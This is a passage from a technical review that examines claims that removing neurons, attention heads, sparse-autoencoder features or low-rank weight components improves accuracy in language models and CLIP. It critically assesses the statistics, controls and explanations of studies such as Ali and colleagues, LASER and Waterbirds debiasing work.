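| SST5 | not reported | 48.83 → 50.70 | 45.74 → 48.23 | 42.53 → 52.85 |
| BoolQ | 70.52 → 78.12 | 75.19 → 82.35 | 86.14 → 87.65 | 82.04 → 84.43 |
| Balanced COPA | 70.80 → 74.40 | 88.80 → 95.20 | 93.20 → 95.40 | 96.80 → 97.40 |

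Accuracy rose in all 23 cases, by an average of 3.7 percentage points. The smallest gain, for Qwen on Balanced COPA, was three questions out of 500 and could be chance. But Llama 2's gain on MMLU was about 670 questions out of 14,000, which is too large to be chance.

For Llama 2, Ali and colleagues compared pruning with three methods that adjust activations while the model runs (Inference-Time Intervention, Contrastive Activation Addition and SADI). Pruning did better than all three on MMLU, SST2 and BoolQ. One variant of SADI did slightly better than pruning on XNLI (64.21% against 63.78%), and another did much better on an Indonesian version of COPA (63.6% against 55.4%). Ordinary fine-tuning on the full training data reached 90.07% on XNLI, so pruning gave only a small part of the improvement that training could on that task.

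Removing random neurons instead changed the accuracy of the three newer models by at most 0.04 points, so the gains depend on which neurons are removed. However, Ali and colleagues don't say whether they ran the same search over layers and fractions for the random sets. If they didn't, they compared the best of 256 attempts with a single attempt. Random removal that barely changes accuracy is also a much milder disturbance than removing the most influential neurons in a layer. A fairer control would remove random neurons in all 256 settings and choose the best setting in the same way.

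### Ten questions or a validation set

The paper contains two accounts of how Ali and colleagues chose the layer and the fraction. In the introduction and an appendix, they write that the ten questions used for scoring also served for this choice. In the description of the method and in the pseudocode, a separate held-out validation set does the job, but they don't give its size. (The text stops at 40% of a layer and the pseudocode at 50%, which would make 320 settings instead of 256.)

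Ten questions would be a very coarse guide for choosing among the 256 settings, because they allow only eleven possible scores, ten percentage points apart. At least 24 settings would have to share the same score, and nearly all the gains in the table are smaller than ten points. In an example with Llama 2 on SST2, the intact model got eight of the ten questions right, and pruning layer 10 raised that to ten. But a setting no better than the intact model would get all ten right about 30% of the time on random SST2 questions.

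One of their own experiments is hard to reconcile with the ten-question account. They repeated the procedure for Llama 3.1 on BoolQ using only questions that the intact model already answered correctly, and accuracy rose to 85.25%, more than with randomly chosen questions. The intact model gets all ten of these questions right by definition, so a search on them could have ruled out harmful settings but couldn't have found one that beat the intact model.

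The chosen settings also look too good to have come from a search on only ten questions. Layer 10, the choice for Llama 2 on SST2, had the lowest test error of all the layers. For Llama 3.1 on SST2, the reported 92.14% equals the best result among the fractions that Ali and colleagues compared on the test set, just ahead of 92.10% and 92.05%. Ten questions can't distinguish between settings with such similar results. Luck, a larger validation set, or some tuning on the test questions could explain this, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell which.

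A larger validation set would make the gains more credible, but the method would then need more than the ten labelled questions it is promoted as needing. Even choosing the best setting on the test questions could not plausibly explain the largest gains. BoolQ has 3,270 test questions, and Llama 3.1 answered about 234 more of them correctly after the removal. Across five random draws of ten questions, that model averaged 82.93%, with a standard deviation of only 0.65 points. The headline figure for Llama 2 on BoolQ is probably a little high, because ten questions gave the best test result of the seven sample sizes tried. Four of the other six gave about 76.3%, still nearly six points above the intact model.

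### Influence is not harm

Suppose a model gives "yes" a logit of 5 and "no" a logit of 4, and the right answer is "no". One neuron adds 3 to both logits. Without it the logits are 2 and 1, so the highest logit falls from 5 to 2 and the model still answers "yes". Another neuron adds 2 to "yes" only. Without it the logits are 3 and 4, so the highest logit falls from 5 to 4 and the model now answers "no". The first neuron has three times the score, but only removing the second corrects the answer. If "yes" were the right answer, the second neuron would have the same score, but removing it would cause an error.

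Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, found neurons of the first kind in practice. They tested an earlier method that scores neurons by the probability of the right answer relative to the whole vocabulary. On 300 four-option questions, doubling the selected neurons' activations raised the probability of the right option by 139% on average, but also raised the probability of the wrong options by 106%. Silencing the same neurons lowered the probability of all four options on 272 of the 300 questions.

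Their own method compares the right option only with the other three and keeps the score's sign. They used five labelled questions per task, each with its options in three orders, to pick the 100 neurons that most lowered the right option's share of the probability, then set those neurons to zero. Accuracy rose in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task. Llama 2 7B went from 56% to about 70% on sentiment and from 56% to about 61% on common-sense questions. However, each test had only 100 questions, each in three orders. This is a more direct search for detrimental neurons than removing the most influential ones, because the score is defined in terms of the right answer.

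In other experiments, removing high-scoring neurons has severely damaged models. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) reports that models specialized in mathematics and programming collapsed completely without the roughly 10% of neurons most specific to the task, but kept much of their performance without 30 to 35% of the less critical ones. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* reports that removing a far smaller set of neurons, which are highly active on many kinds of task, also makes a model's behaviour collapse. These results are compatible with the gains from pruning one layer, because 10% of one layer in Llama 2 is only 0.3% of the model's neurons, and the accuracy search skips any layer where the removal does damage. But they make it unlikely that influential neurons are generally harmful.

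### Shortcuts or a better setting for each task

If the shortcut hypothesis is right, removing a shortcut should help where the cue misleads the model and hurt where the cue works. Ali and colleagues don't test this. They drew the ten questions from a benchmark's training split and measured accuracy on the same benchmark's test split, so they never compare data where a particular cue works with data where it fails. Such data exists in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), which they cite and which presents a suite of tests for how much language models rely on particular shortcuts. Ali and colleagues also don't report how a model pruned for one task performs on the others.

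A simpler explanation is that pruning adjusts the model to the format of each task. For example, the BoolQ prompt asks whether the answer to the question is "encapsulated in the passage". It nearly always is, so a model that answered the prompt as worded would output "yes" even when the correct answer to the original question is "no". Removing neurons that favour "yes" would then raise accuracy even if the model had processed the passage correctly. The two Llama models, which did worst on BoolQ before pruning, also gained the most from it. This fits the explanation, but they also had the most room to improve. A useful comparison would be to add a constant to the logit of "no", chosen on the same validation questions, instead of pruning. If that worked as well, there would be no reason to think that the neurons carried shortcuts.

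Experiments by Li, Pang and colleagues also point to task-specific settings. They took neurons that mattered for only one task, doubled the strength of the helpful ones and silenced the harmful ones. Doing this for sentiment raised Llama 2's accuracy on sentiment by about 6 points and lowered its accuracy on common-sense questions by about 7. Doing it for common sense raised accuracy on those questions by about 6 points and lowered it on sentiment by about 10. Changing neurons that relied on a shortcut useless for both tasks should not produce this pattern.

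There is better evidence for shortcut neurons in models that researchers have deliberately given a shortcut. In *Establishing Trustworthy LLM Evaluation via Shortcut Neuron Analysis*, Zhu, Tu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on half of the word problems in GSM8K's test set, each appearing five times. The model's score rose from 18.5% to 80.0%, mostly because it had seen the answers. They then looked for neurons that behaved differently in contaminated models, which had been trained on test problems, and uncontaminated ones, and whose replacement lowered the contaminated model's score but not the other's. Replacing the activations of about 5,000 such neurons with those of the original model lowered the score to 30.2%. The same procedure changed the scores of models fine-tuned on unrelated instructions or other mathematics problems by at most 1.3 points.

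Here the neurons helped on the benchmark where the shortcut worked, and suppressing them lowered that score. But the method did not fully separate the shortcut from real ability. A model that had learned from GSM8K's legitimate training questions fell from 35.0% to 28.5%. Zhu and colleagues attribute that drop to familiarity with the question format, but some of it could be lost skill. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey, warns that removing shortcut components may also discard useful knowledge.

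### When gradient and ablation rankings disagree

Gradients measure sensitivity, and Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024) argue in *Is Saliency Really Captured By Gradient?* that sensitivity is not the same as importance. For example, if a model's loss is $(w-1)^2$ and training has set the weight $w$ to exactly 1, the gradient is zero, which suggests that the weight is unimportant. But removing the weight by setting it to 0 raises the loss from 0 to 1.

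Ye (2026), in *The Gradient-Causal Gap*, compared the two kinds of ranking in very small transformers. Ten learned to reverse lists of whole numbers and ten learned to sort them, each from a different random start. Every model had four layers, and each layer had four attention heads and one block of neurons, for a total of 20 components. The training lists contained 3 to 7 numbers. Ye tested each model on longer lists, choosing a length from 8 to 11 at which it got between 20% and 75% of the lists entirely right.

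The gradient score was the average size of the gradient of the loss with respect to a component's weights $W_i$, over $B = 50$ batches of the longer lists:

$$G_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left\|\nabla_{W_i}\mathcal{L}_b\right\|_F$$

Like the importance score of Michel and colleagues, it has no sign. Ye compared it with the signed effect of each component on accuracy, measured by mean ablation. The rank correlation between the two measures, which would be 1 if they put the components in the same order, averaged 0.73 for reversal and 0.32 for sorting. In one sorting model it was −0.11.

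Ye calls a component a "gradient bloat" if it ranks at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation. In the sorting model with the negative correlation, ablating two such components raised accuracy on longer lists from 65.0% to 68.5%. In one of the reversal models, the same procedure cut accuracy from 35.5% to 8.5%. Ye reports accuracy on longer lists for only these two models, so the claim that removing high-gradient components can improve generalization rests on a single gain of 3.5 points.

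The gain also comes partly from how Ye chose the components. Ye counted a component as a bloat only if ablating it did comparatively little harm on the longer lists, and then measured the gain on lists of the same length. Selecting for a high gradient alone would not have picked out these two.

Ye reports how removing bloats changed the accuracy of nine sorting models on lists of the familiar lengths. Accuracy rose by 2 to 9 points in five models and fell in four. Ye concludes that some bloats are noise left over from training and others are circuits that overfit the training data, but only one of the nine models lost more than 6 points (it lost 39). The labels also seem unstable, because for eight of the nine models the number of bloats in this test differs from the number Ye lists elsewhere for the same random start.

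The model that gained 3.5 points on longer lists fell from 92% to 86% on lists of the lengths used in training, although that second test may have involved removing three components instead of two. We would expect this drop if the removed components helped at the training lengths but hurt at others. Unfinished training could also explain why removing some components helped, since Ye stopped training a model once it reached 90% accuracy.

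### How far the two studies support each other

Ye's experiments don't include integrated gradients, although Ye presents these results as a challenge to them. The size of a gradient at one point can miss a component's effect entirely, as in the example with $(w-1)^2$, but integrated gradients for a single weight give the exact effect of removing it. The weakness of Ali and colleagues' scores is that they measure the effect on the model's top-scoring answer, which may be wrong.

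Ali and colleagues zeroed hundreds or thousands of neurons in models with billions of weights and tested them on new questions from the same benchmark, whereas Ye replaced the outputs of two of a model's 20 components with averages and tested it on longer lists than it had seen. Ali and colleagues have much stronger evidence of a gain, repeated across models and tasks, but they didn't directly test the shortcut explanation. Ye's experiment clearly changed the kind of input, but the gain occurred in one small model and may be noise.

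Both studies support the claim that a high gradient-based score doesn't guarantee that a component helps, but neither shows that such a score predicts harm. Ali and colleagues had to search by accuracy to find layers where removal helped, and Ye needed ablations to decide which high-gradient components to remove.

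## Removing heads and features from image models

Ali and colleagues suspected that the neurons they removed from language models carried shortcuts, but they never tested for a particular shortcut. Such tests are easier with images, because researchers can paste a bird onto the wrong background and check whether removing a component makes a model rely less on the background. Several of these experiments use CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

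CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn an image and a sentence into vectors of the same length. Training on captioned images makes the vector of an image similar to that of its own caption. If $u$ is the image's vector and $v$ the sentence's, their similarity is

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = \frac{\langle u, v\rangle}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with sentences such as "A photo of a tabby cat" and picks the most similar one, so it needs no further training for a new set of classes. To search a collection, it ranks the images by their similarity to a caption.

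The image encoder is usually a transformer. It cuts the image into square patches, treats each patch as a token, and adds an extra token called the class token. The class token's final vector represents the whole image.

### Suppressing each of 144 heads

In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) suppressed the 144 heads in the image encoder of a Chinese version of CLIP, one at a time. They measured how well the model found the right image for a Chinese caption. Recall at $k$ is the percentage of captions for which the right image is among the top $k$ results, and mean recall is the average for $k$ = 1, 5 and 10.

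Their ablation keeps the head but multiplies its attention to image patches by 0.1, then rescales all of its attention to add up to one. A head that gave 20% of its attention to the class token and 80% to patches would end up with about 71% on the class token and 29% on patches. The ablation therefore also makes the head copy more from the class token, and some of the gain could come from that. For the chosen heads, a factor of 0.02 gave worse results than 0.1.

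The intact model had a mean recall of 79.9% on the validation set of COCO-CN, a collection of photographs with Chinese captions. Suppressing one head in the last layer raised this to 81.1%. Suppressing any other single head usually changed recall by at most 0.3 points, though suppressing the most useful head lowered it by 3.7 points. The 1.2-point gain is probably an overestimate, because it is the best of 144 results and was measured on the same roughly 1,000 images used to find it.

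Lin and colleagues then suppressed every head whose individual ablation had raised mean recall at all. Mean recall on the validation set rose by 2.6 points, more than from suppressing any single head. On the separate test set, it rose from 81.1% to 82.6%, a little over half the validation gain, even though many of the selected heads had given individual gains small enough to be noise.

### Searching for a set of heads

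Since the effects of heads depend on one another, Lin and colleagues also searched for whole sets. One method was a genetic algorithm, which starts with random sets of heads, keeps the best ones, and repeatedly combines and alters them. It scores a set by the average margin between the right image and the most similar wrong one:

$$\mathcal{F} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(S^{\,i}_{\text{right}} - \max_{j} S^{\,i,j}_{\text{wrong}}\Big)$$

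where $S$ is the similarity to caption $i$. The wrong images include the ones that the intact model had ranked highest and a random sample that changes with each generation, so that the algorithm can't simply adapt to a fixed list.

The other method learns a separate suppression factor for each head by gradient descent, much as Nam and colleagues did for language models. For the smallest model, this method took 2 minutes on eight graphics cards, compared with 30 minutes for the genetic algorithm.

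The table shows mean recall on the COCO-CN test set, in percent. Both searches used only the validation set.

| Size of Chinese model | Intact | All individually detrimental heads | Genetic algorithm | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 81.1 | 82.6 | 83.8 | 84.3 |
| Large | 82.4 | 83.8 | 84.7 | 85.3 |
| Huge | 85.1 | 86.7 | 87.0 | 88.0 |

The English versions of CLIP gained 1.3 to 2.6 points on a similar English test after the removal of heads chosen using 1,000 training images. Lin and colleagues report their largest gain, 11.1 points, for finding captions for images in the full COCO-CN collection. The images used to choose which heads to remove are part of that collection, but make up only about 5% of it.

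The genetic algorithm suppressed between 28% and 40% of all heads, far more than the three that Nguyen, Bair and Kolter removed from language models. Lin and colleagues don't report a comparison with random sets of the same size. Suppressing that many heads at random would probably hurt accuracy, because some single heads matter a lot, but the comparison would show how much the choice of heads contributed.

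The gains carried over to other photographs. Removing heads chosen on COCO-CN raised the base model's mean recall on Flickr30k-CNA, another Chinese collection, from 80.4% to about 83%. Choosing the heads on Flickr30k-CNA itself added less than half a point more. Compared with removing heads, fine-tuning the whole model on the same 1,000 COCO-CN images did as well or better on COCO-CN but worse on Flickr30k-CNA.

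The ablated models did worse on images that weren't photographs. In ReCoS, a benchmark with twelve kinds of image, the base English model's average recall at 1 rose from 74.8% to 77.4% on natural images but fell from 17.1% to 14.6% on pictures of code, calculations and Chinese text. For pictures of code alone, it fell from 27.7% to 20.3%. Lin and colleagues point out that these pictures look very different from the ones used to choose the heads, and that CLIP wasn't trained for such tasks. The lack of training explains why the scores were low before ablation, but not why they fell. It seems more likely that some of the suppressed heads were useful for reading text or code but not for ordinary photographs.

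### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The retrieval experiments don't show why the heads were detrimental. To study why, researchers often use Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, where the model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, most waterbirds are on water and most landbirds are on land, so the background is a spurious feature.

The images fall into four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background type. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. According to *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (2022), that group is usually waterbirds on land. If the background matched the bird in 95% of images, a model that used only the background would be 95% accurate overall, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

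CLIP has this problem even without training on Waterbirds. One version had an overall accuracy of 68.81% but a worst-group accuracy of only 22.43%. Random guessing would get 50%, so the background must often have affected the prediction more than the bird did.

Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, looked for the attention heads that lead CLIP to classify birds by their background. Earlier researchers had identified such heads by reading descriptions of what each head represents, then removed them by hand. Yeo and colleagues instead used only images where the background contradicts the bird, and looked for heads that dominated the decision more often when CLIP was wrong than when it was right. They replaced those heads' outputs with averages, and found that zeros worked equally well. They report a gain in worst-group accuracy of more than 50% over other methods that don't retrain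 the model. But their method also strengthens the heads that carry information about the bird, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of removal alone.

### Splitting activations into features

A single head or neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. It rewrites a vector $x$ from inside the model as a sum of features:

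$$x = \sum_j f_j(x)\, n_j + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Each feature has a fixed direction $n_j$ and an activation $f_j(x)$, which measures how strongly the feature is present. The vector $b$ is constant, and $\epsilon$ is the part of $x$ that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. There are many more features than numbers in $x$, but training pushes most activations to zero for any given input. This is meant to make each feature stand for one recognizable thing, such as water or blond hair. Ablating a feature means subtracting its term from the sum and then running the rest of the encoder, as *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes.

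In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on each of the 12 layers of a CLIP image encoder. Each autoencoder split vectors of 768 numbers into 49,152 features. To find features related to the background in Waterbirds, they compared average activations on images with and without the background cue and selected every feature whose difference exceeded a threshold chosen on a validation set. They then zeroed the selected features in one layer at a time and measured accuracy on a separate test set.

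They chose the threshold under two rules. Under the strict rule, they looked for the best overall and worst-group accuracy together. Under the relaxed rule, they prioritized the worst group and let accuracy on the other groups drop by up to 4%. The table shows the highest worst-group accuracy among three autoencoders per layer, and the overall accuracy that went with it under the relaxed rule.

| Layer | Worst group, strict rule | Worst group, relaxed rule | Overall, relaxed rule |
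|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 22.43% | 22.43% | 68.81% |
| 0 | 22.43% | 22.43% | 68.81% |
| 1 | 22.43% | 30.84% | 69.68% |
| 2 | 24.61% | 24.61% | 68.99% |
| 3 | 24.14% | 33.96% | 68.86% |
| 4 | 23.21% | 27.73% | 70.19% |
| 5 | 22.74% | 36.60% | 70.07% |
| 6 | 22.43% | 33.18% | 70.04% |
| 7 | 22.43% | 28.66% | 70.62% |
| 8 | 22.43% | 24.92% | 71.30% |
| 9 | 22.74% | 22.74% | 70.19% |
| 10 | 22.43% | 22.43% | 68.81% |
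| 11 | 22.43% | 23.83% | 69.12% |

Layer 5 gave the best result under the relaxed rule, raising worst-group accuracy by 14 points and overall accuracy by 1.3 points. These percentages are consistent with a worst group of 642 images, of which the model classified 144 correctly before and 235 after. Across all 5,794 test images, it classified only about 73 more correctly, so the other three groups must have lost about 18 correct answers between them.

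Under the strict rule, seven of the twelve layers didn't improve, and the best gain, at layer 2, was 14 images. Even under the relaxed rule, layers 0 and 10 didn't improve. Joseph and colleagues suggest that a broad cue like the background is easier to isolate in the earlier layers, before the model mixes it with other information.

Ablating random features never changed worst-group accuracy by more than the equivalent of two images, so the gains depend on which features are removed. Applying the same procedure to the model's own neurons changed neither accuracy in any layer, presumably because the search on the validation set found no group of neurons worth removing.

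The layer and the autoencoder make a large difference, though. At layer 5, the other two autoencoders reached only 25.55% and 22.43%. The 36.60% is the best of 36 test results, one for each combination of layer and autoencoder, so it is probably somewhat too high. But several neighbouring layers also gained about ten points.

A feature also depends on how the autoencoder was trained, so it isn't part of the network in the way a head is. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* proposes testing this by training a second autoencoder from a different random start, ablating the feature that best matches the original feature, and checking whether the effect on the model is similar. A single match may not be enough, because the second autoencoder can split one feature into several.

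Removing one feature may also have little effect. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), suppressing a single feature throughout the image lowered the correct aircraft's logit by only 0.098 on average. The evidence for each aircraft was spread over many features.

Joseph and colleagues got clearer results when the cue was written text. CLIP can mistake an object for a tiger if someone writes "tiger" on the picture. Removing 495 features that responded to such writing raised accuracy from 54% to 79% on one set of these pictures, and by 4 to 6 points on two others. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 points.

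### When a neuron is the wrong unit

In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) had more success with neurons than Joseph and colleagues, but only in some models. They took three networks already trained on other images and used the neurons in each network's final representation as inputs to a linear classifier for Waterbirds.

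To see which neurons responded to the background, they used integrated gradients to attribute each neuron's activation to the pixels of the image. If $a_i$ is the attribution map of neuron $i$, its score is

$$s_i = \text{mean of } |a_i| \text{ over the bird} \;-\; \text{mean of } |a_i| \text{ over the background}$$

averaged over the training images. They kept the neurons with the highest scores, discarded the rest, and trained a new classifier on what was left. This differs from the ablations above, because the classifier could adjust to the loss.

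In ResNet-50, an older image classifier, keeping 100 of the 2,048 neurons raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7% and overall accuracy from 83.1% to 88.0%. The second network, RegNetY, also improved. Having fewer inputs could help just by reducing overfitting, so Darbinyan and colleagues repeated the selection after a random rotation, which replaces each neuron with a mixture of all the neurons. With 300 of these mixtures, worst-group accuracy was 55.8%, lower than with no selection. The gain therefore depended on the original neurons and not just on having fewer inputs.

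In DINOv2, the third network, discarding the low-scoring neurons made the results worse. Its neurons' scores varied less than those in ResNet-50, and Darbinyan and colleagues conclude that most of its neurons were neither purely about the bird nor purely about the background.

A small example shows why that defeats removal. Let $b$ be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let $g$ be +1 for a water background and −1 for land. Suppose a network has two neurons:

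$$n_1 = b + g, \qquad n_2 = b - g$$

Suppose two neurons compute $n_1 = b + g$ and $n_2 = b - g$, where $b$ represents the bird and $g$ the background. A classifier that adds them gets $2b$, so it always identifies the bird. Both neurons are equally sensitive to the background, and removing either one stops the background terms from canceling. For example, removing $n_2$ leaves $b + g$, which is 0 for a waterbird on land. It is more useful to remove the direction $n_1 - n_2$, which equals $2g$ and contains only the background.

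Darbinyan and colleagues looked for such directions by training a linear autoencoder to put bird information, background information and everything else into separate parts. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it needs labels for both the bird and the background. A classifier that used only the bird part had higher worst-group accuracy in all three networks, including DINOv2. In ResNet-50 it reached 78.7%, eleven points more than selecting neurons. The background information in DINOv2 could therefore be removed, but not by deleting individual neurons.

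### When removing a spurious feature hurts

Even if researchers can isolate a spurious feature perfectly, removing it may not improve accuracy. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, compared models trained with and without such a feature. Their simplest example is a linear model with two real features, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and a spurious one, $s$:

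$$y = 2z_1 + 2z_2, \qquad s = z_1 + \alpha z_2$$

The only training example has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$, so $s = 1$ and $y = 2$. Many settings of the weights fit this example, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. Without $s$, the model gives $z_1$ a weight of 2. With $s$, it gives $z_1$ and $s$ a weight of 1 each, because $1^2 + 1^2$ is less than $2^2$. It then predicts

$$z_1 + s = 2z_1 + \alpha z_2$$

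The training example contains no information about $z_2$, which should have a weight of 2. The model without $s$ gives $z_2$ a weight of 0, and the model with $s$ in effect gives it a weight of $\alpha$. The spurious feature therefore helps if $\alpha$ is between 0 and 4 and hurts outside that range. For example, if both real features are 1, the right answer is 4, and the model without $s$ predicts 2. The model with $s$ predicts 3 if $\alpha = 1$, but −1 if $\alpha = -3$.

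Deleting $s$ from the trained model without retraining would also make it wrong on its training example. Only $z_1$ would be left, with a weight of 1, so the model would answer 1 instead of 2.

Removing one spurious feature can also make a model rely more on another. Khani and Liang add a third real feature and use two spurious ones:

$$y = 2z_1 + 2z_2 + 2z_3, \qquad s_1 = z_1 - 3z_2, \qquad s_2 = z_1 - 3z_3$$

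The training example is again $z_1 = 1$ with the other real features at 0, so $s_1 = s_2 = 1$. The smallest weights that fit are 2/3 each for $z_1$, $s_1$ and $s_2$. If we remove $s_2$ and retrain, $z_1$ and $s_1$ get weights of 1 each. The model now relies more on $s_1$, and its effective weight on $z_2$ goes from −2 to −3, when it should be 2.

They found similar effects in neural networks. One experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs. The task was to say whether the person was wearing lipstick, and the spurious feature was whether they were wearing earrings.

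| Group | Share of images | Trained with earrings feature | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Training without the feature raised accuracy by 26 points for the worst group but lowered it by one point overall, because the groups where the feature helped were larger.

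In another CelebA experiment, Khani and Liang used both earrings and hair colour as extra inputs. Removing hair colour lowered accuracy for people with earrings but no lipstick from 37.0% to 33.3%, as the second linear example would suggest. These networks had only 1,000 labelled training images. In a separate test with handwritten digits, the difference between training with and without the spurious feature shrank with more data, because more examples leave fewer weights for that feature to influence.

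## Removing layers, experts and parts of weight matrices

Deleting a direction worked in DINOv2, but deleting neurons did not. Sharma and colleagues had tried something similar on language models in 2023. Using their method, LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), they split a weight matrix into parts, deleted the smallest ones and checked whether accuracy rose. They didn't need to know what each part represented.

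### Splitting a matrix into parts

A weight matrix turns one vector into another. Singular value decomposition writes the matrix $W$ as a sum of simpler matrices:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Part $i$ measures how far the input points along the direction $v_i$, multiplies that by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and adds the result to the output along the direction $u_i$. The directions $v_i$ are at right angles to one another, and so are the $u_i$. The rank of the matrix is the number of parts with a non-zero singular value. Keeping only the $r$ parts with the largest singular values gives the rank-$r$ matrix closest to the original.

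In this invented matrix, the columns are the inputs "Madrid" and "Paris", and the rows are the logits of "Spain", "France" and "the".

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&-6\\-6&2\\4&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&-4\\-4&4\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-2&-2\\-2&-2\\4&4\end{pmatrix}$$

The part that tells the two cities apart has a singular value of 8, and the part that favours "the" for both cities has a singular value of 6.9. Given "Madrid", the whole matrix assigns "the" a probability of 88% and "Spain" 12%. Removing the smaller part raises the probability of "Spain" to 98%.

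If the part that favours "the" had been larger, the same procedure would have kept it and deleted the useful part. Singular values measure how large a part is, not whether it hurts predictions, so LASER still has to test accuracy to find which parts to remove.

### The search and the gains

The search covered the two matrices in each layer's feed-forward network, because reducing the attention matrices had helped less. Sharma and colleagues tried keeping various fractions of each matrix's full rank, from 90% down to 1%. The seven fractions they list give 448 settings for the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B. They picked the most accurate setting on 20% of each dataset and measured its accuracy on the other 80%.

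| Task | RoBERTa | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (recalling facts) | 17.3 → 19.3 | 13.1 → 24.0 | 35.6 → 37.6 |
| HotpotQA (harder open questions) | 6.1 → 6.7 | 19.6 → 19.5 | 16.5 → 17.2 |
| FEVER (true or false claims) | 50.0 → 52.3 | 50.2 → 56.2 | 59.3 → 64.5 |
| Gender from a biography | 87.5 → 93.7 | 70.9 → 97.5 | 75.5 → 88.4 |
| Profession from a biography | 64.5 → 72.5 | 75.6 → 82.1 | 85.0 → 86.7 |
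| TruthfulQA (true or false statements) | 56.2 → 56.2 | 54.9 → 55.6 | 50.5 → 56.2 |
| Epistemic reasoning (does one sentence follow from another?) | 37.1 → 41.8 | 37.1 → 38.3 | 44.8 → 63.4 |
| WikidataQA (completing facts) | 28.0 → 30.7 | 51.8 → 65.9 | 59.5 → 62.0 |

Accuracy rose in 22 of 24 cases, stayed the same in one and fell by 0.1 points in another. The test sets contain between 1,600 and 53,000 examples, so most of these gains are too large to be due to chance.

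Some of these gains may not reflect better reasoning. On epistemic reasoning, which has two possible answers, RoBERTa and GPT-J both started at exactly 37.1%, most likely because both gave the same answer to every question. Always giving the other answer would then score 62.9%, and Llama 2 reached 63.4%. On TruthfulQA, Llama 2 rose to 56.2%, exactly what RoBERTa scored before and after the removal, so it may have ended up giving one answer to nearly every statement. Repeating one answer can't explain GPT-J's 97.5% on gender, but that gain could come from correcting a bias towards one of the two answers.

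The best layer differed by task. For GPT-J, which has 28 layers numbered from 0, it was layer 27 for CounterFact, 24 for FEVER, 18 for profession, 14 for gender and 7 for TruthfulQA. Most of the best settings for GPT-J and Llama 2 were in later layers, and many kept only 1% of the rank.

Deleting a matrix completely could give better results than keeping it whole, but worse results than keeping a low-rank version. In such cases, comparing only the whole matrix with no matrix would make it look harmful, even though part of it was useful. Using singular values to decide what to remove may matter less than it seems, because zeroing the smallest individual weights in the later layers gave a similar improvement for GPT-J on CounterFact.

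The reduction also made GPT-J slightly worse at predicting text like its training data. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, rose from 4.8 to 5.0 when Sharma and colleagues reduced an input matrix and to 4.9 when they reduced an output matrix.

### Common words that compete with the answer

On the CounterFact questions that LASER corrected, the intact GPT-J had mostly answered with common words such as "the" or "of". These questions tended to be about facts that were rare in the training data. When Sharma and colleagues kept only the small parts of the matrix, which LASER removes, the model gave either common words or wrong answers of the right type. They suggested that the small parts hold answers that conflict with the right one, and that mixing these with the right answer produces a common word.

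Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, proposed a more specific explanation, that feed-forward layers learn which words usually follow the latest word, whatever came before, while attention learns to work out the answer from the context. After "Madrid is located in", the word "in" alone makes "the" likely, but the answer "Spain" also depends on "Madrid".

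They tested this in a two-layer transformer trained on sequences of 256 characters. One character served as a trigger. Half the time, the character after a trigger was the sequence's own answer, which varied from one sequence to the next. The other half, it was a generic character that was the same in every sequence and stood in for "the". Each sequence ended with a trigger, and the model had to predict the next character. To find the answer, it had to look back at what had followed earlier triggers.

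The trained model gave the generic character a probability of about 0.5, matching the data. When Chen and colleagues removed the second feed-forward layer, the model gave the sequence's own answer a probability of about 0.98. The second attention layer had already learned to attend to the answer and ignore the generic characters. This is one of the few gains with a tested explanation, because the researchers controlled what the model had to learn and could check which layer stored it.

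Whether that layer is detrimental depends on which answer counts as right. Chen and colleagues measured the loss on clean data, where the generic character never follows a trigger, and found that removing the layer lowers it from about 0.69 to 0.02. But on data like the training data, the generic character is right half the time, and the model without the layer gives it a probability of at most 0.02. Removing the layer therefore raises the loss on the final character from 0.69 to about 2. The layer persisted through training because it was useful for the training task.

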